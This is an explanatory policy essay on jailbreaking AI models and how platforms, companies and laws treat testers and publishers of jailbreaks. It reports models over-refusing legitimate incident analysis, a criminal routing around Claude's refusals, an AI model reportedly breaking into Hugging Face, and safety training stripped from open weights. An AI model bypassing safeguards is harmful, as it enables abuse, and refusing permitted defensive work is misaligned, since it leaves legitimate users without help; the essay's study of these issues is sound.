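Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that people can run it on their own computers. Users of these open-weight models can remove the safeguards. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes doing this to Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The modified model refused only about 1 percent of the harmful requests in two sets of tests.

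Publishing a jailbreak for a model that people can download adds little danger, because someone with modest skill and money can get the same result without it. Publication also can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded. Companies that have built products on the model can still learn of the jailbreak and add their own classifiers, and publication may help the developer with the next version.

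Jailbreaking a closed model gives attackers less once an open-weight model can do the same task. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. If the gap were that short for dangerous abilities too, a 90-day embargo on publishing a jailbreak would cover most of the period in which it gave attackers something new. But the estimate is an average across many tests, and the gap could be much longer for biology or cyberattacks.

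Trim's product suggests that the difference still matters to some criminals. He used GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, to write reports on how to exploit weaknesses, but kept Claude for the most serious ones. His tutorial also recommended other models when Claude kept refusing. Repairing Claude would have made his product worse but would not have put him out of business.

### Why failed reports are easier to find

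People have more reason to speak publicly about a report that a company ignored than about one that led to a quick repair, because they have a grievance and are free to talk. A quick repair makes a duller story, and the person who reported the problem may have signed a confidentiality agreement that forbids telling it.

Suppose a company receives 200 serious reports in a year, repairs 180 of the flaws and ignores the other 20 reports. If most of the people whose reports led to repairs have signed confidentiality agreements, and five of the people it ignored write articles, the public sees five failures and hardly any of the 180 repairs. The same five articles could have appeared if the company had ignored 150 reports.

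The complaints by Kuszmar, Mindgard, Barton-Cooper and the researcher who waited 94 days can't show how often reports fail. They also don't show that Anthropic is worse than its competitors, even though three of the four concern it. Garraghan told Hart that Mindgard had chosen Claude partly because of Anthropic's emphasis on safety, and a company that invites reports will disappoint more of the people who send them. The complaints do show that a detailed report about dangerous output can end up in the wrong queue, even at a company with a published process for receiving it.

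Developers could replace much of this guesswork with numbers. They know how many reports they received, how many they confirmed and how long each repair took. They could also search their records for a posted jailbreak and count the accounts that used it before the post, after it and after the repair. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang had to base their estimates on data from decoy computers, while an AI company has the actual requests.

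## How websites and AI companies enforce the line

An AI developer's records show what a user typed, but not why. Forum operators know even less, because they see only the post. Both can still close accounts, and someone who jailbreaks models in public usually needs an account with the developer to test the model and one with a forum to tell people about it.

### Reddit closes a forum

In December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum where more than 229,000 members discussed ways around AI safeguards. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reported that visitors found only a notice that the community had violated Rule 8. A user on X said Reddit had given members no warning.

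Reddit's Rule 8, "Don't break the site", forbids interfering with the normal use of Reddit. In an undated clarification of the rule, Reddit mentions unregistered bots, unauthorized scraping and software that opens accounts in bulk. None of this obviously describes people discussing how to jailbreak ChatGPT. PiunikaWeb mentions speculation that the prompts might interfere with Reddit's data deals with companies like OpenAI, but quotes no explanation from Reddit.

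Bans like that of r/ChatGPTJailbreak are rare. Reddit reports that 76.7 percent of its community bans in the second half of 2025 were for spam, and that 98.4 percent of the rest were largely because the communities had no moderators. All other reasons account for about four bans in a thousand. Unless Reddit counted r/ChatGPTJailbreak as spam or as unmoderated, its ban is in this last group, where an explanation would have been most useful.

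*r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*, a post on the blog RoboRhythms, argues that Reddit wanted to discourage open discussion of jailbreaks. It has no evidence of Reddit's motives, but its practical objection to the ban is stronger. Members had also used the forum to compare how strict the safeguards were becoming, and closing it didn't stop anyone from jailbreaking. PiunikaWeb found that displaced members were moving to Discord servers, where outsiders can less easily see what they share. Still, the closure probably deterred a few casual abusers, since a large public forum is where someone with no skill would look first.

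### X's new terms

X changed its terms of service on 15 January 2026. According to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*, the previous version had no explicit clause on jailbreaking. The new one banned attempts to bypass X's controls, "including through 'jailbreaking', 'prompt engineering or injection'". Prompt engineering ordinarily means wording a request well, and the clause banned it only as a way to bypass those controls. PiunikaWeb credits Pliny with spotting the change and says violators could lose their accounts.

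The wording of this change doesn't ban talking about jailbreaks, though some people read it that way. X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) summarizes the change as "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services". Those services include Grok, the chatbot built into X, so a user who jailbreaks Grok there breaks the terms even if she never tells anybody. Posting a jailbreak for Claude doesn't interfere with X's services, and Pliny was still announcing jailbreaks of other companies' models on X in June and July.

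X made users responsible for the prompts and outputs they post. If someone posts a model's instructions for making a bomb, X can judge them as it would any other such instructions. X issued another version of its terms on 9 October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service*.

### Accounts that AI companies closed

The 2024 proposal for a safe harbor includes the best-known early record of suspended testers. Longpre and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research, and that Midjourney had done so most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check whether the suspensions were reasonable. They also acknowledged that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

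The exception is Reid Southen, the artist whose tests found plagiarism in Midjourney's images. Southen, who also co-wrote the proposal, told VentureBeat that three bans from Midjourney had cost the artist nearly $300. Southen said the first came within eight hours of investigating and posting the results. Midjourney also changed its terms to warn users whose copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The timing suggests that Midjourney reacted to the publicity, but an automated system could also have flagged the requests.

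In October 2026 OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher who posts on X as log4j. 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese news report based largely on screenshots, describes the case. On 23 October log4j wrote that OpenAI had deactivated the account, which held about $500 in credit, for "Cyber Abuse". Two days earlier log4j had published an analysis of the software in a 2025 Samsung television. The researcher swore they had never used OpenAI's models to hunt for malicious vulnerabilities or write attacks, only to reverse engineer (take apart to understand) their own devices.

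*'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) describes similar reports from other users, some of whom had received warnings or restrictions after asking Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to reverse engineer hardware or their own code. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied on X that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries" and that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex. On 3 November log4j posted an email in which OpenAI apologized, restored access and said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, but did not explain what had gone wrong.

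OpenAI admitted its mistake, which makes this case clearer than most. But log4j was studying a television, not testing a safeguard, and OpenAI's rules allowed the work. A tester who jailbreaks ChatGPT to show that it will help with a bomb has broken the rules, however good her reasons, so OpenAI could suspend her without misjudging what she did.

### How a company decides

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes how the company usually enforces its rules. Classifiers, reasoning models and other automated systems flag possible violations, which staff may review. OpenAI then chooses a response, such as a warning, an account limit or a ban, based partly on how severe the violation was and whether the user has broken the rules before. It may tell the user why. The user can appeal by email, though OpenAI warns that misusing the complaints process may itself lead to action.

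Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* also lists repeated violations of the usage policy among the grounds for a ban. For customers who connect their own software to Claude, the company bases warnings on how much forbidden activity it sees across the whole account. It can put an organization on hold because of unusual activity, even if an individual member's account is in good standing.

Suspending accounts for repeated forbidden requests is hard on careful testers. To measure how often a jailbreak works, a tester has to run the same forbidden request perhaps forty times. In the company's records, she looks more persistent than someone planning a poisoning who got an answer on the second try. If she works in a university laboratory, her colleagues may lose access too.

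Automated safeguards can also mistake a victim for an attacker. 凤凰网 reports that an internal OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face first used Claude Opus and Fable to study the attack, but the models refused many requests because their safeguards treated analyzing the attack as carrying one out. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and reconstructed a timeline of about 17,000 actions by the attacker.

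Companies can learn more about a user's purpose when they investigate by hand. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) explains why the company banned a cluster of accounts that probably originated in China. The users had generated comments and cartoons attacking US technology policy, but they had also asked ChatGPT to edit work reports and help design systems for monitoring social media, which made the purpose of the cartoons much clearer. Such investigations take too long to do for every account that a classifier flags.

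### When most of the people flagged are honest

Even an accurate detector can flag more honest people than abusers, because there are more honest people to flag.

Suppose 10,100 people try to get around a model's safeguards in a month. Of these, 10,000 have harmless reasons, such as testing the model or curiosity, and 100 want to hurt somebody. A detector flags 95 percent of the abusers and 5 percent of the others. Staff then check every flagged account and judge nine in ten correctly.

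| Group | People | Flagged by the detector | Suspended after the staff check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest testers | 10,000 | 500 | 50 |
| Abusers | 100 | 95 | About 86 |

If the company suspended everyone the detector flagged, 84 percent of the suspended users would be honest. The staff check spares 450 of those honest users but also clears about nine abusers. Even with the check, more than a third of the people who lose their accounts have done nothing harmful.

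Let T be the number of honest testers and A the number of abusers. If the detector catches a share s of the abusers and wrongly flags a share f of the testers, it flags more testers than abusers when

T / A > s / f

Here s / f is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, so the detector flags more testers than abusers once testers outnumber abusers by more than 19 to one. Cutting the error rate among testers to 1 percent raises that limit to 95 to one. The example has 100 testers for every abuser, so the better detector would still flag 100 testers for every 95 abusers it flags.

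Nobody outside the companies knows the real ratio, and the companies may not either. But the British survey by Grosse and Ebert suggests that attempts made for fun or out of curiosity are common, and people planning serious violence must be far rarer.

The example probably overstates how well a detector can distinguish testers from abusers. A tester who wants to know how the model would respond to a criminal sends what a criminal would send. A detector that uses only the request can't flag her less often than the criminal, so it would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 testers along with the 95 abusers. Better engineering wouldn't help unless the company also had other information about the user.

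Companies may still have good reason to flag people. Briefly suspending 500 testers may be justified if one of the 95 abusers is about to get the last step of a nerve agent recipe. But it matters a great deal whether those testers get their accounts back in two days, in eleven, as log4j did, or never.

### What the official figures show

Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals every six months. The figures below come from its *System Trust and Reporting* and its previous report, and the percentages are calculated from those figures.

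| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3 percent | 10.6 percent |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. The company may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse bans. The totals include bans for any reason, such as opening an account from an unsupported country, so they don't show how many banned users were testing safeguards.

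They don't give an overall error rate either. Only about 3.5 percent of the bans in early 2026 led to an appeal. A person who has lost a year of work has much more reason to appeal than somebody who runs a thousand fake accounts, so the success rate among appeals could be much higher than the share of mistaken bans overall. Still, 42,000 reversals in six months is a lot, and some users with good grounds for an appeal surely never filed one.

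OpenAI counts warnings to users as suspensions of service in its European figures, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. The suspension totals therefore include some people who never lost access.

Users sometimes can't tell whether they have received a warning or lost their account. In a July 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, *Account Deactivated*, one user quoted a reply in which the company upheld its decision "to issue a warning" and refused to consider further appeals, but said the account had been fully deactivated. Another forum user, in *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, said that OpenAI had closed an account in June over security tests of the user's own app, then rejected the appeal. Both reports come from the users themselves, and an abuser could tell the same story. But when rvarella asked about unexplained rejections in *Account Deactivated*,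 a reply that appears to come from OpenAI's support staff confirmed that a "known issue" had wrongly deactivated some accounts.

### Ways to make fewer mistakes

One remedy is the advance registration in the 2024 proposal. If 6,000 of the 10,000 honest testers in the example registered and the company exempted them from automatic suspension, the detector would wrongly flag 200 people instead of 500. Any abuser who managed to register would be exempt too.

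The exemption should apply only to suspensions, so that registered testers still face the same safeguards as the public. Registration also gives the company a list of its critics and a way to keep some of them out. The testers Longpre and colleagues consulted in 2024 had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its research programs. Some applicants without connections heard nothing back.

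Giving reasons for a ban has fewer drawbacks. log4j could learn almost nothing from the words "Cyber Abuse", and a person can't answer an accusation without knowing what it is. In Germany, people who used the official complaint portal for online platforms in 2025 complained mainly about poorly justified account suspensions and unexplained removals of content, according to heise online's *DSA Report*. A company can reasonably worry that a detailed explanation would teach abusers how to avoid the detector, but it could name the rule, the date and the conversation without revealing what triggered the flag. An abuser would still learn which conversation was flagged, but could probably have guessed that anyway.

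A person rather than a classifier should then review the appeal. Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies in early 2024 and found evidence of an appeals process at only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Anthropic now has a form for banned users, but warns that replies are taking longer than normal. Reviewing its 398,000 appeals at ten minutes each would take about 66,000 hours, or roughly 75 people working full time for six months. A company of Anthropic's size can afford that. Ten minutes is enough to see that someone was working on a television, but perhaps not to judge a long conversation about chemistry. At an hour each, the same appeals would need about 440 people.

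An appeal helps a tester only if the company's rules allow the reviewer to reverse the suspension. The reviewer in log4j's case could restore the account because OpenAI allows reverse engineering. But a reviewer who applies the ban on circumventing safeguards as written has to uphold a suspension for jailbreaking, even if the tester acted in good faith. Faster appeals would therefore do little for testers unless companies also exempted good-faith research, as the technical safe harbor would.

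European users can also take some disputes to an outside body. OpenAI's letter mentions this route, but it depends on the company's cooperation. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes many cases in which a platform didn't send the disputed content, so the center ruled for the user by default without examining it. The center also wants platforms to make sure users can challenge account suspensions. In a jailbreak dispute, the company would have to hand over conversations that might contain dangerous instructions, so it would need reviewers it could trust with them.

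All of these remedies cost money or let a few more abusers through. Doing nothing also has a drawback, because people who lose access to the big companies' models can switch to others. Koebler found that people doing reverse engineering were moving to open-weight models, which nobody can lock them out of. Abusers can do the same, and the companies then lose the chance to notice them.

### Which posts each rule catches

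Websites could let people discuss jailbreaks but not post working jailbreak prompts. The table compares this rule with the existing ones across the six degrees of publication from the bookshop example: a complaint in words, a redacted transcript, the full output, a general description, the exact prompt and a ready-made tool.

| Rule | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Reddit's ban of r/ChatGPTJailbreak | All six degrees in that forum, even a complaint in words |
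| X's terms of January 2026 | No degree of publication as such, only the act of bypassing safeguards on X's own services |
| AI companies' bans on bypassing safeguards | No degree of publication as such, but the testing behind a post, and a ready-made tool if it runs on the company's model |
| A rule against posting working prompts | The exact prompt and the ready-made tool |

Reddit removed the harmless posts along with the dangerous ones. AI companies' rules against bypassing safeguards can instead miss dangerous posts. They apply to a tester who tries a jailbreak and publishes only a vague complaint, but not to someone who copies a stranger's jailbreak onto a forum without trying it.

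A rule against posting working prompts targets the danger more closely, but it would miss a chatbot's full output that contains a recipe for a nerve agent. A site needs a separate rule for such recipes, whether a chatbot or a person wrote them. A ban on working prompts would also stop readers from checking a claimed jailbreak themselves.

Moderators would also have trouble applying a rule that depends on whether a prompt works. They would have to test the prompt on Claude, which Anthropic's usage policy forbids, and it might work only once in fifty tries or have stopped working the day before. A site could instead remove any prompt that the poster presents as working. Most of the removed prompts would be harmless, since few of those in the *PrompTrend* study worked, and people would learn to post prompts without saying what they were for. The site could remove fewer harmless prompts by allowing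 each one once the developer had confirmed a fix.

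## What the law lets a tester do and publish

A company can close a tester's account on its own, but it needs a court to make her pay damages, and only the government can send her to prison. Under US law, her legal risk from testing a model depends mostly on how she got into the system, while her risk from publishing depends mostly on what she wanted readers to do with the material.

### Breaking the terms of service

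A user who accepts a developer's terms enters a contract, and jailbreaking usually breaches it. The breach isn't a crime, but the company may sue. To win more than a token sum, it would have to show that the breach cost it money, and a few dozen forbidden prompts cost very little. Someone who reposts a stranger's jailbreak without ever opening an account has no contract to breach.

OpenAI came close to using this kind of testing against a critic in February 2024. The New York Times had sued it for copyright infringement and offered as evidence articles that ChatGPT had reproduced. OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products. It made the accusation in its defense and didn't sue over it, but the word might still alarm a doctoral student who doesn't have the Times's lawyers.

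### When testing becomes hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, forbids obtaining information from a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. Prosecutors and some courts once applied "exceeding authorized access" to people who were allowed to use a computer but did so for a forbidden purpose. On that reading, jailbreaking a model could have been a federal crime if the usage policy prohibited it.

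The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had looked up a license plate for money in a database he was supposed to use only for police work. The Court held, 6–3, that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. A person who is allowed into a part of a computer doesn't violate the act by entering it for a bad reason.

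A tester who sends forbidden prompts from her own account is misusing access she already has, as Van Buren did, so prompting alone probably doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Some doubt remains because the Supreme Court left open whether only technical barriers limit access or whether contracts and policies do too. A developer could also argue that its classifier is a technical barrier, but a classifier tries to predict whether an answer would do harm rather than locking the tester out of a file or database.

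Her risk rises if her prompts make the chatbot reveal another customer's conversations, which she has no right to see, or if she comes back after the company has told her to stay away. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaking a site's terms wasn't enough for liability under the act, but that continuing to use the site after a written demand to stop was.

### The Justice Department's promise

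In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. *Policy Pulse* attributes the policy to years of talks between the department and the hacker community. The department also told prosecutors not to charge people merely for breaking a website's terms, for example by creating fictional accounts on a hiring or housing site.

Companies can still sue, state prosecutors can still apply their own computer crime laws, and the department can change its policy. The policy's protection for research is also limited to testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability". A model that rates the same job application lower under a different name has a flaw, but not obviously a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop in January 2026 that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".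 HackerOne had asked the department to explain how the policy applied to AI, and Cohen said industry had to act in the meantime.

This gap may matter less for tests of bias than it seems, because a tester needs a promise of non-prosecution only if she may have committed a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington ruled that researchers who wanted to set up fake job profiles to look for discrimination wouldn't violate the CFAA merely by breaking the websites' terms. The gap is more serious for someone who is banned and opens a new account to study harmful advice, because she has taken a legal risk and may have no security flaw to justify it.

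### What the Copyright Office said about prompting

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film. Software is copyrighted too, so testers worried that the ban might cover AI safeguards. Every three years the Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions, and security researchers already have one.

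In the 2024 round, a petitioner requested an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. A group of academics, HackerOne and others wanted it to cover many kinds of harmful output. The Justice Department's computer crime section stressed the value of such research. In *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, agreed that the research was valuable and probably fair use, but recommended refusing the exemption because testers hadn't shown that section 1201 was the obstacle to their work.

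The Register considered three obstacles that testers had described. A login system controls access, and breaking into one could violate section 1201. But a tester who opens a new account after a ban logs in with valid credentials, which most trial courts don't regard as circumvention. A rate limit, which caps how many requests a user can send in a given time, only makes the tester wait.

The third obstacle was the Register's finding that the safeguards don't control access in the sense of section 1201, because a "near infinite variety of prompts" will get past the filters in the ordinary course of use. A jailbreak prompt also doesn't disable anything, since the system processes it like any other prompt. If the company punishes the tester, it does so because of how it interprets its terms of service.

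The evidence also suggested that the harm came from the companies' control of their own services. One research team left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main jailbreak study partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts. An exemption from copyright law wouldn't have reopened those accounts. After Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen, he opened two more accounts to finish the work, and the Register saw no evidence that Midjourney had threatened a section 1201 claim over them.

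The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another government agency, disagreed on one point. It argued that using a jailbreak to extract a system prompt that the developer had trained the model to keep secret would be circumvention, and it supported an exemption. This could matter for models whose developers keep their system prompts secret, though it would matter little for Claude, whose system prompts Anthropic publishes. NTIA also suggested interpreting the existing security research exemption to cover some work on biased or infringing outputs. The Register declined, partly because nobody had formally asked to expand that exemption.

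The Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, said the refusal was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy considered the reasoning good news because testers can now cite it if a company threatens them under section 1201. Geiger had argued for the exemption on behalf of the Hacking Policy Council. They warned, however, that bypassing encryption for research on something other than security probably remains illegal. A court could also reject the Register's interpretation, which she based on a record she called thin.

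The table combines her findings with the likely position under the CFAA.

| What the tester does | Section 1201 | CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks a chatbot by prompting it from her own account | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Opens a new account after a ban | Probably lawful | Risky, especially after a written demand to stay away |
| Changes her internet address to avoid a rate limit | Probably lawful | Unsettled |
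| Uses a customer's stolen password or access key | Lawful according to most trial courts | Very likely illegal |
| Breaks into the login system | Probably illegal | Very likely illegal |

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which opponents have contested. The exemption for good-faith security research should therefore continue until October 2030. The Office has grouped requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March 2027.

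If AI testers ask for an exemption again, they will need examples of research that people gave up because of section 1201. They will also have to deal with the Register's warning that an exemption could backfire by implying that testing outside it is illegal. She also had doubts about allowing research on a company's servers without its permission, because running many prompts costs the company money.

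### When instructions lose their protection

In the US, the First Amendment protects much speech that most people would call reckless, including many instructions for dangerous things. It limits what prosecutors can do to a tester, and often what a victim can win from her in court. Because it restrains the government, it doesn't help a tester whom Reddit bans or one who has signed a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI.

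One exception is incitement. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish a call to break the law only if the speaker means to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A jailbreak prompt doesn't urge readers to do anything, and they may not use it for months, so this exception will rarely apply.

Helping someone commit a crime is a more plausible charge. In 1993 a contract killer murdered three people in Maryland, following advice from *Hit Man*, a manual published by Paladin Press. The victims' relatives sued, and in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment didn't block their claim. But Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of that dispute, that it intended criminals to use the book, and a publisher who contests that point is in a much better position.

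Congress wrote a similar requirement into a 1999 law on weapons. The law makes it a crime to distribute information on making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction while intending it for a violent federal crime, or to give such information to a particular person while knowing that he plans such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

### A recipe, a prompt and a tool

Suppose a tester gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent and posts **the full output** to show that the safeguards failed. The 1999 law covers this kind of information, but she doesn't want anyone to use it, and she isn't giving it to a particular person who she knows plans an attack. She has probably committed no crime under that law, even though her post could help somebody kill people. If she sent the same text to a man who had just told her that he wanted to gas a train station, she could go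 to prison. (Export controls may further restrict some technical information about weapons.)

**The exact prompt** is one step further from the harm. It contains no chemistry, and readers can use a universal jailbreak for thousands of purposes, most of them harmless. A researcher or hobbyist who posts one on X to embarrass a developer is very unlikely to be aiding a crime. Posting the same prompt on a criminal forum, with advice on using it for ransomware, would be much stronger evidence of intent. Training members of Boko Haram to use it would be riskier still, because US law forbids giving expert help to designated terrorist organizations. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld that ban even for training in peaceful activities.

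**A ready-made tool** gets less protection because it does something as well as expressing something. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but still barred a hacker magazine from posting a program that unlocked DVDs. Section 1201 bans distributing tools for circumvention, and the exemptions granted every three years don't lift that ban. A tool that only sends jailbreak prompts may fall outside the ban if the Register is right that these prompts don't circumvent anything.

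A ruling on the CFAA also helps toolmakers. *Policy Pulse* reports that in August 2026 an appeals court found Amazon unlikely to show that Perplexity, an AI company, had accessed Amazon's servers when customers sent Perplexity's browser agent there. The court regarded the agent as a tool and the customers as the ones accessing the site. By the same reasoning, someone who publishes a testing tool wouldn't be responsible under the CFAA for every login its users make, and a tester who lets an agent run her prompts would be responsible for the agent's access herself. The court left open claims under contract law and other laws.

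US courts are even more reluctant to stop a publication in advance than to punish it afterwards. In 1979 a judge temporarily blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. CNAS has proposed a process for authorizing the disclosure of jailbreaks, but officials would have great difficulty forcing a tester to wait for authorization if she had not signed an agreement.

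US law mostly leaves the decision about posting a dangerous prompt to the person who has it. This protects critics from officials who dislike their findings, but it also protects careless people unless someone can show they meant to help a criminal.

### Microsoft's case against sellers of access

In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it later named Storm-2139. The group had used access keys stolen from customers to sell ways around the safeguards on Microsoft's AI image service. (An access key identifies a customer's software to the service, much as a password identifies a person.) Microsoft sued under the CFAA, section 1201, a federal racketeering law and other laws. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group used.

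Most of what the group did would have been unlawful even if the buyers had made only harmless images, because the group broke into a service with stolen keys and sold the use of them. The CFAA forbids trafficking in passwords and similar information with intent to defraud. The section 1201 claim may be weaker, given what the Copyright Office wrote about valid credentials and guardrails. A researcher who finds a jailbreak on her own account and posts it for free hasn't stolen or sold anything, so Microsoft's suit has little bearing on her legal position.

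### Sexual images of children

A tester who checks whether an image model will produce sexual images of children can break the law if the model produces one. Federal law bans making, possessing and distributing such images, including computer-made images that look just like photographs of a real child and altered pictures of an identifiable child. A separate law covers obscene drawings and other renderings. None of these laws has an exception for research, and a company's safe harbor can't create one because a company can't waive criminal law.

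A person who has fewer than three such images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police has a defense, but only against a charge of possession. In 2002 the Supreme Court held a ban on wholly computer-made images unconstitutional, partly because making them involved no real child, and Congress passed a narrower law the next year. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of privately possessing obscene AI-made images but let charges of producing and distributing them go ahead. A tester would be unwise to rely on that distinction, because a successful test produces an image.

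The UK has tried to solve this problem. In November 2025 its government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations to test whether models will make such images. The testing could also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The same bill makes it a crime to possess or supply AI tools designed to produce sexual images of children. The authorization scheme seems better than US law, which discourages honest testers from checking for one of the worst things an image model can do. But it protects only testers the government authorizes, so a hobbyist would still be committing a crime.

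### Other testing in the UK and Latvia

For most other kinds of testing, the UK gives testers less legal protection. Its Computer Misuse Act of 1990 bans unauthorized access and has no specific defense for good-faith research. A cross-party amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require ministers to report within 12 months on whether testers need such a defense, but it would not create one. According to *Policy Pulse*, a House of Lords committee had sat twice by early September 2026 without reaching the amendment.

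In July, Latvia published a draft that would let people probe the systems of essential service providers and critical infrastructure operators for vulnerabilities. It would protect them only if they caused no disproportionate burden and endangered neither the system nor its data. *Policy Pulse* objects that a careful tester could lose her protection because a fragile system crashed. Testing a hosted chatbot is less likely to crash anything, but it raises a similar problem because the tester can't know how dangerous an answer will be until she gets it. If the law judged her only by that answer, she would be protected only when the safeguards worked.

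### The European Union's promise to evaluators

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) covers both testing and publication. Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

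The signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to their models and to publish criteria for choosing them. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, by legal or technical means, for testing a model or publishing what they find. The promise has five conditions:

- The evaluators don't deliberately disrupt the service, unless the company allows it.
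- They don't deliberately access or use confidential user data in violation of EU law. If they come across such data, they collect no more than they need, don't share it and delete it as soon as they legally can.
- They don't deliberately use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety.
- They don't use their findings to threaten anyone. Publishing on an agreed schedule doesn't count as a threat.
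- They follow the company's public disclosure procedure, which can't hold up publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, except in unusual cases.

The code's terms are better for critics than most of what developers offer elsewhere. They rule out closing an account in retaliation, which HackerOne's safe harbor doesn't expressly do, and the wait of about six weeks is half the usual 90-day embargo. But a company can take longer if publishing would materially increase a systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm). A working universal jailbreak for biological weapons could easily qualify, and the code sets no maximum delay for such cases.

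The promise also covers only evaluators within the company's access arrangements. The translator in Lisbon lives in the EU, but she can't count on the promise if she tests chatbots on weekends without applying to anyone. Someone who joins OpenAI's biology bounty may not qualify either, and has signed an agreement to keep every finding secret.

### What American bills would change

Klyman and colleagues suggested in 2024 that Congress extend the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill with a safe harbor for research on social media, to AI services. They warned that exempting testers only from section 1201 would not be enough, because they could still face claims under the CFAA. Congress has not enacted such a safe harbor.

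A narrower federal measure is part of the annual defense bill, which the House passed by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026. It would have regulators write rules so that many federal contractors can receive reports of security vulnerabilities in the government systems they run. *Policy Pulse* notes that the Senate's version had no equivalent. The measure would give some testers somewhere to send their reports, but it wouldn't protect them from lawsuits and doesn't cover jailbreaks.

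States have been more active. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten measures in seven states. Four of the measures had become law by August, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The measures require large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks. None creates an offense for researchers or makes them liable, but none gives them a safe harbor either.

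Most of these measures concern disasters with more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and no authorized security test comes close to that. But Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, worries that developers who have to show regulators how they prevent AI-assisted cyberattacks will have another reason to refuse any request that resembles one. Michigan's bill, for example, covers an attack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" without separating criminals from people hired to test a client's network. Disclose.io acknowledges that this is an inference, and that developers refused such requests before anyone drafted the bills.

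Connecticut's law handles testing best. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorization, or beyond it, that damages data or a system, so an authorized test isn't an attack. But the definition doesn't prohibit a developer from blocking the test or suspending the tester. It also does little for someone who jailbreaks the developer's own model, because the developer would have to authorize the test.

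## Ordinary users as testers, and what deters them

Most rules for testers are written for people who set out to test a model, but many people find flaws while using one for something else, such as homework or a letter to a landlord. In lay auditing, ordinary users test deployed systems without special access or training.

The idea of ordinary users as testers comes largely from *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021), which collected 15 cases of people investigating harmful behavior in systems they used. In one, a man posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and Twitter's software cropped the colleague out of the preview. Other users tried their own pictures and posted evidence for and against a pattern. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it.

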